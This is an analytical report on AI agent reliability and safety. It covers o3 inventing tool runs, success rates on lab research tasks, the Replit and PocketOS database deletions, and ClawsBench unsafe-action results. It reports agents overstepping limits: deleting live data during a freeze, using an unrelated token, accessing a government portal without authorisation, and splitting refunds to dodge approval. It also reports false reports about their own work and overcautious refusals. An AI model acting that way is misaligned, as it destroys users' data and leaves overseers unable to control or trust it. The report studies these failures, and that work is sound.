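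Kalai and colleagues supported their argument with proofs and a review of how popular benchmarks score answers, but they did not show that changing the benchmarks would make models more honest. Their account also fits false facts better than false actions. The incentive to guess applies to both, but another part of the account concerns facts that are rare in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday, which a model cannot infer from any pattern. Whether an agent ran a program is not such a fact, because the conversation normally contains a record of every tool call.

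### Reasoning that the model can no longer read

Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce suggested another cause that is specific to reasoning models. OpenAI's software removed o3's chain of thought after each reply, so on the next turn the model had access to its answer but not to the reasoning behind it. When a user then asked "How did you get this?", o3 could output either a statement that it had no record or a plausible account, such as having run a program to find a large prime number.

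Transluce proposed this as a hypothesis but did not test it. A developer could easily test it by asking the same follow-up questions with the earlier reasoning kept and with it removed, then comparing the answers.

Lost reasoning can't be the only cause. In OpenAI's missing-image test, o3 answered deceptively 87 percent of the time, even though a question about a missing chart doesn't depend on any earlier turn. Lost reasoning better explains how o3 defended its claims than why it first made them.

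Models can often identify their own fabrications when training rewards them for doing so. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, describes a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to confess when it had broken its instructions. Across five hallucination tests, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2 percent of cases and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9 percent, so it confessed to about 93 percent of its hallucinations. In another 11 percent of cases, it confessed when it had not hallucinated, so about one confession in five was false.

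For an employer, a confession is more useful than the confidence ratings in the Princeton study, which barely separated most agents' failures from their successes. But a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected. A refund agent that misreads the returns policy will truthfully report that it followed the policy as it understood it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and then shelved it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, meaning that it did things its instructions or permissions didn't cover (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September).

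An agent can exceed its authorised scope without fabricating anything, for example by paying a customer a refund without the required approval and reporting the payment accurately. The shelving is therefore not evidence that false reports increased again. But it is a reason not to assume that each new model will be more reliable than the last, because less than a month earlier OpenAI had presented better respect for authorised scope as one of GPT-6 Astra's improvements.

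The decision also affects how to read a series of system cards. Developers publish full cards for the models they release, so a model that fails its safety tests may never get one. If developers hold back their less reliable models, the published rates will fall more smoothly than the rates among all the models they train. The published rates are the relevant ones for customers, who use only released models.

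### Lower rates and more false reports

A lower rate of false claims does not guarantee fewer false claims, because newer models also make more claims. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But the share of replies with at least one error fell by only 3 percent, because GPT-5.5 made more claims in each reply.

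In OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, 12.9 percent of GPT-4o's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7 percent of o3's. But o3 made more claims per reply, averaging 7.7 correct ones to GPT-4o's 6.8. This works out at about 1.1 wrong claims per reply, up from 1.0 for GPT-4o. The share of replies with at least one major error also rose, from 20.6 to 22.0 percent.

Agents that take more actions face the same arithmetic. If an agent reports n actions in a task and each report has a probability f of being false, independently of the others, then

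expected false reports = n × f

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the old refund agent handles simple returns with five reported actions each, and 2 percent of its reports are false. It averages 0.1 false reports per task, and 9.6 percent of tasks contain at least one. Only 0.5 percent of the new agent's reports are false, a quarter of the old rate, so the shop gives it complicated orders that take 40 reported actions each. It averages 0.2 false reports per task, twice as many as the old agent, and 18.2 percent of tasks contain at least one.

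| | Old agent | New agent, same returns | New agent, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported actions per task | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Share of reports that are false | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| False reports per 1,000 tasks | 100 | 25 | 200 |
| Tasks with at least one false report | 9.6% | 2.5% | 18.2% |

When the tasks are held fixed, the new agent's reporting is four times as reliable. But if the number of actions grows in proportion to the length of the task, keeping the number of false reports per task constant requires the rate per action to halve each time the time horizon doubles.

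Independence is a simplification because false reports probably cluster. An agent that falsely claims to have run a program may go on to describe its output, its running time and the tests it passed. Clustering does not change the expected number of false reports, but it lowers the share of tasks that contain any.

Heavier use can also cancel out a lower rate, as when the shop gives a better agent more refunds to process. If OpenAI's staff gave GPT-6 Astra 43 percent more tasks of the same kind than they gave GPT-5.6 Sol, they would see the same number of tasks with minor flags from both models.

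The shop can limit the damage even if the agent doesn't become more honest, because many fabricated actions are easy to check against a record that the agent doesn't write. The shop's software can compare every reported refund with the payment provider's log and hold any case where they don't match. This works for payments, tool calls and test results. It doesn't work for a claim to have read the whole order history before deciding, because the software can confirm that the agent opened the file but not that it took the contents into account.

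## Success rates on AI laboratories' own research tasks

OpenAI and Google have published how often AI agents finish the tasks their own staff give them, so METR's benchmark trend can be compared with real work. At OpenAI, success rates on research tasks lasting several hours at least doubled between March and October 2026. But the task length at which its agents succeed 80 percent of the time appears to be minutes rather than hours, and it may have grown much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. The evidence for the short length is stronger than the evidence for slow growth, because the growth estimate depends on small differences between success rates and on how staff chose what to delegate.

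### How OpenAI draws, times and judges the tasks

OpenAI published its first figures on 6 September 2026. The tasks are actual requests that members of its research organisation made to coding agents. OpenAI counts people who manage research projects or build infrastructure as researchers. An AI agent classifies the outcome of each task, and OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person. METR instead timed people on most of its tasks.

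OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 work sessions or 50 users. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes some of the most open-ended work, since records rarely show whether a research idea was good. The remaining tasks are likely to be easier to check than research work as a whole.

In its September figures, OpenAI counts a task as a success even if a person intervened. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. OpenAI does not separate one-line clarifications from help that saved a failing task, though they mean very different things for reliability. If a refund agent completes 60 percent of its hardest cases but needs help with over half of those, it completes fewer than 30 percent alone.

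The headline figures in OpenAI's 18 November update count only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). This is a stricter standard than the earlier post's, so the rates in the two posts don't form a single series.

### Success by length and type of work

The November update gives rates for two task lengths. The last column follows from them:

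| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 25% |

Agents now fail less often on tasks of a given length than they used to. If the tasks within each length group stayed comparable, reliability has improved on the fixed-task reading. But it is still far too low to leave an agent to work alone, because someone has to check every task when the agent gets only 46 percent of them right.

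Success rates depend more on the type of work than on its length. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* relays figures for broader categories between August and October, when agents succeeded on 69 percent of communication tasks, 58 percent of analysis tasks and 43 percent of research infrastructure tasks.

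The success rate is 54 percentage points lower for writing serving code than for monitoring a run, and 11 points lower for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Part of the 54-point difference may come from length, because monitoring tasks could be shorter on average. Even so, a manager at OpenAI can predict many failures from the kind of work alone.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what agents can do. By his reading, agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show whether the task length is growing.

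Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data show because he didn't want to count every failure against the agents. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and sometimes the tools fail.

He compares these lengths with a prediction from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among models METR tested, the 80 percent horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Extending that relationship to the newest models gives horizons of about nine hours, 33 times the length at OpenAI, and about six hours, 41 times the length at Google. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, overestimated the length by a factor of more than 100.

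Naam acknowledges that steady exponential growth would close even this 33-fold gap fairly soon. The gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work doubles every four months, it will reach the length that the index predicts for today in under two years. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so that real work is falling further behind the forecasts.

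Four months is a short time to see this. OpenAI measures progress of 16.4 points a year on an internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14. At five points per doubling, the horizon should double every 3.7 to 4.3 months. METR's trend therefore predicts only about one doubling between June and October, and Naam's claim requires that most of that doubling did not happen.

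### Checking the claim against OpenAI's rates

The rates for the two task lengths allow a rough check. Suppose that tasks of two to four hours behave like tasks of 2 hours 50 minutes, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and that tasks of four to eight hours behave like tasks of twice that length. A logistic curve like METR's can then pass through both rates. Its slope β per doubling of length is 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. The curve gives these horizons:

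| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |
| 80% horizon if one task in ten is impossible | 15 min | 26 min | 1.7 times |

These estimates support Naam on both points. The 80 percent horizon was about 15 minutes in October, and in seven months it grew by less than a third, a doubling time of about 19 months. At that pace, five doublings would take eight years. The 50 percent horizon doubled in about five months, only slightly slower than METR's benchmark trend. Measured by doubling time, reliability on OpenAI's own work improved much more slowly than capability.

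The estimate of slow growth is very sensitive to small changes in the measured success rates, however, because it extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. If agents had succeeded on 33 percent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37 percent it would be 10 minutes. The same changes to the March success rate put the horizon at 22 minutes or 6 minutes. Between March and October, the 80 percent horizon could therefore have halved or quadrupled. The 50 percent horizon moves much less, because it lies closer to the measured tasks.

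OpenAI's charts also cover other task lengths, so Naam had more data than two pairs of rates. His 16-minute figure is therefore more credible than the rough estimate, but the difficulty with growth remains. Agents that succeed 80 percent of the time on short tasks have few failures to count, and classifier errors make up a larger share of those failures.

Impossible tasks cause a similar problem. If one task in ten has no solution, a perfect agent scores 90 percent, and an agent that scores 80 percent has completed 89 percent of the solvable tasks. Allowing for this lengthens October's 80 percent horizon from 16 to 26 minutes and raises the growth since March from 1.3 times to 1.7 times. Naam says that such adjustments don't alter his overall conclusions. He is clearly right about the size of the gap, because ten minutes is small compared with nine hours.

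### Why the horizons are so far apart

Much of the gap probably comes from the estimates assuming different workers. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the task. Naam notes that METR expected an expert in the field to be as much as ten times faster, which fits METR's earlier comparison of outside contractors with its own staff. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers working on code they know, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take an outsider 2 hours 40 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold.

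OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies. Naam considers the tenfold difference and notes that his gaps are larger. But his comparison uses a projected horizon of nine hours. The longest 80 percent horizon on the METR chart in his essay is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the length at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff had stronger models by October, so a fair comparison would be between 15 and 33 times.

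Timing outsiders for one horizon and staff for the other can explain a gap between the two horizons, but not slower growth in one of them. If outsiders always take ten times as long as staff, both horizons still double over the same period.

Internal work is also messier than a benchmark. METR acknowledges, in a list that Witkin quotes, that its tasks have to suit automatic scoring, which limits how open-ended they can be and how much judgement they need. Its agents also don't have to coordinate or compete with other agents, and few of its tasks require efficient use of a scarce resource. At OpenAI, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October, and experiments need expensive computing time. Lee adds that workplace goals can change during a project, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

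### When staff change what they delegate

A success rate on real work depends on what people hand over as well as on how good the agents are. Suppose that a shop gives its agent 1,000 jobs a month that would each take a person three hours. Some are routine and some involve disputed orders. When a better agent arrives, staff trust it with more of the disputes:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
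| Routine jobs | 720 of 800 (90%) | 480 of 500 (96%) |
| Disputed orders | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| All jobs | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The overall success rate stays at 80 percent even though the new agent is better at both kinds of work. With the old mix of jobs, it would have succeeded on 89.6 percent, and failures would have fallen by almost half. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, wouldn't reveal this improvement, because all 1,000 jobs are equally long.

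Success rates can also overstate an agent's improvement. If staff learn that the old agent is bad at disputes and give it only 100 of them, along with 900 routine jobs, its success rate rises to 85 percent even though the agent hasn't changed. OpenAI warned in November that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of its reported gain.

There are signs of both effects at OpenAI. In September it reported that staff were delegating higher-level work more often, which would hide improvement. But it also sorted the agents' output using a classification of research work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and found that technical help and monitoring had grown notably since January. Agents later succeeded most often on these kinds of work, so growth in them would exaggerate improvement.

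A change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole gain. If agents had always succeeded on 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of everything else, monitoring would have had to grow from nothing to 39 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks to raise the overall success rate from about 25 percent to 46 percent. Some real improvement is much more likely, though its size is uncertain.

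How closely researchers supervise agents can also affect measured success rates. A researcher watching one agent may correct it as soon as it has trouble, even when it would have recovered alone. The same researcher running four or more agents has less time to step in, so more runs end without help, and some of these will be successes. In its February report, METR found that running several agents at once complicates measures based on how long each task takes. It may also complicate counts of unaided successes.

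OpenAI could remove most of the uncertainty about the mix of tasks by weighting each month's results as if staff had always delegated the same kinds of work. It would learn even more by giving each new model a fixed sample of old tasks, with the original files and instructions.

METR (2026) tried something similar on a public research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR chose this kind of problem because people have worked on it so thoroughly that any further gain is likely to be useful. It measured the size of each gain instead of setting a pass mark, so it could tell models apart with fewer runs.

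METR gave six models up to $10,000 each per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to speed up training, but careful checks showed that their gains were noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. All the models worked on the same real problem, so changes in what people delegate can't explain the newer models' improvement. People needed about 16 hours of work, at a cost of about $2,500, for each one-percent gain, so the agents' gains were still small for the money they were allowed to spend.

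### Automatic tests and human reviewers

METR's benchmark and OpenAI's records also differ in who decides whether a task has succeeded. In 2025, METR compared automatic grading with a fuller human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found that none of its code was ready to use as it stood. Much of the code worked but lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was poorly written.

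METR later asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review code from newer agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of it. The agents couldn't revise their work after criticism, as human contributors normally do, so they may have been able to write acceptable code. But the result shows that a test-based success rate can mislead an employer who wants work that needs no further attention.

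The choice of grader affects the 80 percent horizon much more than the 50 percent one. If an agent passes the tests on 98 percent of very short tasks and reviewers reject a fifth of what passes, it meets the reviewers' standard on 78 percent of even the shortest tasks, so it has no 80 percent horizon. It still has a 50 percent horizon, at the task length where it passes the tests 62.5 percent of the time. If reviewers kept rejecting a fifth while the agent got better at passing tests, only its 50 percent horizon would grow. A lower constant rejection rate could produce the slow growth at 80 percent that Naam describes.

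OpenAI's classifier may be stricter than an automatic test, because it can use evidence from after the agent finished. It may also be more lenient than a maintainer. OpenAI's researchers told the company that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, and some complained of "AI slop". If the classifier checks only whether the researcher accepted the result, it will miss any mistake the researcher missed.

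Such mistakes can take time to find, even when experts are looking for them. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it revised 14 of the manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Anyone counting successes on the evening of the release would have included all 17.

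### Faster progress at Anthropic

Evidence from Anthropic seems to contradict Naam. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

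The assessment led several forecasters to expect major advances sooner. They included the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and the researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz regards the speed-up as what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting all along.

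These forecasts and Naam's figures measure different things. METR's 1.9 is the growth rate of a capability index on well-defined tasks. Naam disputes using that index to infer how long a job an agent can dependably finish at work. The index can rise twice as fast as before while agents keep failing one in five 15-minute tasks, if those failures come from ambiguous requests, faulty tools or careless mistakes that the index barely measures. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* warned that performance on real tasks might lag far behind performance on benchmarks, and that many of its predictions have been strikingly accurate.

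Anthropic's figures can't show whether reliability is improving as fast as capability. The company reports that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises, so the figure includes work that a person helped to finish. The figure measures how much of the company's work agents take on, weighted by how long the work would take people, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It could have risen just as quickly if engineers had become more willing to delegate work and correct it afterwards.

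## Whether accidents shrink as agents take on larger tasks

AI agents probably cause fewer accidents per action on ordinary work than they did two years ago. But people also give them more to do, check less of their work and connect them to systems where mistakes do more damage. Total harm could be growing even if agents have become safer on any given task. Nobody publishes data on accidents, actions and losses together, so the evidence on each has to come from separate sources.

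### Expected harm as a product

The expected harm from an agent over some period is

expected harm = number of actions × chance of an accident per action × average severity

Severity is the average over accidents, not over all actions, because accidents may cluster among the actions that can do the most damage.

Suppose the old refund agent takes 1,000 actions a day, has an accident on one in 1,000 and loses the shop $100 each time. The new agent's chance of an accident is five times lower. The shop responds by giving it ten times as many actions, including orders on which an accident costs more:

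| | Old agent | New agent, same work | New agent, larger work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of an accident per action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Average loss per accident | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Accidents per day | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Expected loss per day | $100 | $20 | $400 |
| Expected loss per action | 10 cents | 2 cents | 4 cents |

The shop's agent now takes ten times as many actions, each action is one-fifth as likely to cause an accident, and each accident costs twice as much. The expected daily loss therefore rises fourfold, from $100 to $400, even though the expected loss per action falls by 60 percent. To keep the daily loss at $100, the chance of an accident per action would have had to fall twentyfold.

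The chance of an accident also has two parts:

chance of an accident = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that nothing stops it

A better model mainly makes an agent less likely to attempt a harmful action. Approval steps and limited permissions make the attempt less likely to succeed, and backups reduce the damage if it does. Two database deletions, nine months apart, show how much each factor matters.

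### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent nine days building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's coding agent. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack (2025). Lemkin declared a freeze on changes and, by his own account, told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make any.

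Around 18 July the agent deleted the app's live database anyway. SaaStr says this database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records, and that the agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. The agent could reach the live data because the app's test and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one the next day and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's introductory guide already said that a rollback would undo database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation. The false report did not cause the deletion, but it could have made the accident much worse, because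 a user who believed it would have given up on data that one command could restore.

SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but Lemkin did not publish the whole exchange, so outsiders can't check this. The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for a project Lemkin had built in days, largely to test the tool.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He told users that the company was separating test and live databases automatically, improving its restore function and building a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything (Fortune, 2025). Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation. Soon afterwards, heise online's *Artificial intelligence* described the separation as still in beta. According to Replit's later documentation, users turn on a separate live database when they publish an app.

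Most of these changes would protect a user regardless of how good the agent is. SaaStr points out that a gap remains because a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze once the user leaves it. Lemkin had complained on 20 July that the agent broke a new freeze within seconds.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6.

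The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from a file unrelated to the job. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deleting data. The volume held the live database, and deleting it appeared to erase the backups too. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and had not checked.

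The next morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's systems carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

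Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that already existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work needed. Railway's website had long delayed deletions by 48 hours in case users changed their minds, but the API that the agent used had no such delay. Railway added it that week.

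### What a better model would have prevented

Some of the failures in the two cases came from the agent and others from what people had left it able to do:

| Failure | Could a better model avoid it? | What would limit the harm from any model |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: changes during a freeze | Yes, by following the instruction | A setting that blocks changes |
| Replit: false claim that the data were lost | Yes, by checking the documentation | A restore function that the user controls |
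| Replit: one database for testing and live use | No | Separate databases |
| PocketOS: wrong guess about what the volume held | Yes, by checking first | A token that works only in the test system |
| PocketOS: token taken from an unrelated file | Only if it also respects limits on its authority | A token that works only for web addresses |
| PocketOS: instant deletion | No | A delay, and backups stored elsewhere |

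Crane was already paying for what he calls the most capable model in the industry, which he mentions because he expects to be told he should have bought a better one. His project's settings also included explicit safety rules. His case shows that a leading model and written rules are not enough to prevent such an accident. It can't show that better models cause accidents just as often, because one deletion among an unknown number of runs is compatible with almost any accident rate.

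The PocketOS agent also needed some skill to do this much damage. A weaker agent might have stopped at the mismatched credentials and asked for help, or failed to find a token that worked. The agent's capability made its attempt more likely to succeed, and the attempt was harmful because the agent didn't check what the volume held.

In explaining their failures, Replit's agent said it had "panicked", and Cursor's listed the rules it had broken. These explanations are no better evidence of what went wrong than o3's accounts of programs it never ran. Railway confirmed the command and the token, which is much better evidence and points to permissions that the companies could change within days.

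### How much people delegate

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public data on exposure, meaning how much agents do and how closely people watch them. It covers use of Claude Code and 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built.

Half of Claude Code's turns (the time from when it starts working to when it stops) last less than about 45 seconds, and that figure barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The rise was steady across model releases, so greater capability was probably not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that people were also coming to trust the tool and trying more ambitious work.

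Claude Code users hand over more control as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions allowed it to act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed.

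That kind of supervision works better for slow mistakes than fast ones. Someone who sees a refund agent misunderstanding a policy can stop the agent before it replies to the customer. Nobody watching the PocketOS agent could have been expected to notice the deletion, understand it and intervene within nine seconds.

Larger tasks also get less supervision. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions customers' agents took on the simplest tasks and 67 percent of those on complex tasks. That leaves 13 percent and 33 percent with nobody involved. The 87 and 67 percent figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

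Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but these few actions could still cause most of the harm. Suppose that the shop's new agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 80 of them irreversible, with one accident per 5,000 actions of either kind. If an accident costs $5 when someone can undo it and $10,000 when nobody can, the expected daily loss is about $10 from the reversible actions and $160 from the irreversible ones. The irreversible actions would then account for 94 percent of the loss. If their share of all actions doubled to 1.6 percent, the total loss would nearly double.

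Whether an action is reversible depends partly on the system the agent is using. Until that week in April, users could not undo the deletion of a volume through Railway's API. Since then, they have had two days to undo each deletion, and this required no change to any model.

Overall use is also growing fast. Anthropic reports in a later study that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where developers store code, more than doubled after late 2025. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Failures on short fixed tasks fall more slowly, taking about four months to drop by nearly half on METR's logistic curve. If Claude Code's accident rate fell only that fast, it did not keep up with the growth in use during those weeks. The comparison is crude because new users tend to give the agent small jobs and approve each step, and few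 products keep doubling their users that quickly.

### Unsafe actions on ClawsBench

Evidence on whether more capable agents have fewer accidents is mixed. Agents broke τ-bench's rules far less often as models improved, and stronger models tended to break fewer of ShellBench's safety criteria. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) found no such pattern.

The agents use working imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, so any damage they do affects no one. Twenty of the 44 tasks test ordinary work. The other 24 are safety tasks, which tempt the agent into doing harm, for instance by sharing a folder that contains confidential contracts. Software compares the services' databases before and after each run. On safety tasks, it gives a negative score for harmful, irreversible actions and zero if the agent does nothing. The unsafe action rate is the share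 of safety runs with a negative score.

Six models ran in the OpenClaw harness, with written guides to each service and a prompt that included five safety rules:

| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Unsafe actions on safety tasks | 95% interval for unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 8–40% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 10–38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 3–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 3–27% |
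| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 0–15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 11–35% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, had the highest success rate and tied with the weakest model for the most unsafe actions. Li and colleagues conclude that capability and safety did not move together among these models.

The intervals are wide because each model had only about 120 safety runs on 24 tasks. No two models differed significantly in success or safety after the group corrected for multiple comparisons. The results are therefore compatible with a modest positive or negative link between capability and safety. All six models also belong to roughly the same generation, whereas the Princeton study covered about two years of releases. ClawsBench can show that the most successful model available isn't necessarily the safest, but it can't show whether agents have become safer over time.

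GPT-5.4's low rate partly reflects excessive caution. It refused to continue in 39 runs after seeing a harmless warning in the imitation services. A refund agent that refused every request would cause no accidents, but it would be useless to the shop.

Comparing each model with and without the guides and the prompt gives a clearer result. Without them, the models succeeded on 0 to 8 percent of ordinary tasks and acted unsafely on 0 to 4 percent of safety tasks. Many runs ended within three steps because the agent couldn't work out how to use the services. The models were safe because they couldn't do the work, and they became more dangerous once they knew how. An agent that can do nothing has no accidents, so accidents have to rise at first as capability grows, but whether they fall again later is an open question.

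Averaged over the whole study, agents succeeded 23 percentage points less often on tasks that involved several services than on tasks that involved one, and their unsafe action rate was 10 points higher. Li and colleagues caution that the multi-service tasks may simply have been more complex. Either way, an employer who moves an agent from single-service jobs to larger ones shouldn't assume that its old accident rate still applies.

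Unsafe behavior also depended on the harness. With the same guides and prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 23 percent of safety runs in OpenClaw and 33 percent in Google's Gemini CLI. OpenClaw blocks all but six commands unless someone approves an exception, while Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI allows actions by default when its safety checks fail. Removing the safety rules from the prompt raised the model's rate in Gemini CLI from 33 to 48 percent.

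All these rates are far higher than an employer would see in normal use, because Li and colleagues designed the safety tasks to provoke violations.

### Competent action beyond an agent's authority

Greater skill should make some harms rarer and could make others more common. A more capable agent is less likely to type $54,000 instead of $54 when issuing a refund. But if the shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above $500, the agent might split a $900 refund into two payments of $450 to avoid the wait. It can do this only because it understands the rule, so more capability doesn't prevent such evasion unless the agent has also learned to respect the rule's purpose.

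The most serious examples from 2026 are of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised harmful actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

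AISI's finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra respects the limits of its authority better than its predecessor, and with the model's much lower rate of misleading reports. The results can all be right, because a model may be more truthful about its work and behave better on ordinary coding tasks, yet still go further than it should when a task gives it an incentive to. A simulation designed around one kind of overreach also can't show how often a model would overreach that way in normal use.

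An agent can also recognise a limit and still break it. In one ClawsBench task, a legal document prohibited amending some contracts until the client had received notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, identified this restriction but treated it as a malicious instruction planted in the document. Its safety rules required it to ignore such instructions, so it changed all five contracts.

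Counting unauthorised but competent actions together with careless accidents can hide opposite trends. If careless accidents fell from 90 to 30 a year while unauthorised actions rose from 10 to 30, the total would fall from 100 to 60. Harm could still rise if the unauthorised actions did more damage on average, and they might well, since an agent that can get past a restriction can reach whatever the restriction was protecting.

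### Severity in incident records

Public databases of AI incidents are the main source on how severe accidents are. The AI Incident Database has entries for both deletions (its *SaaStr* page covers the Replit case and its *PocketOS* page covers the other). These records describe individual accidents well, but they don't record how much people use agents, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from them.

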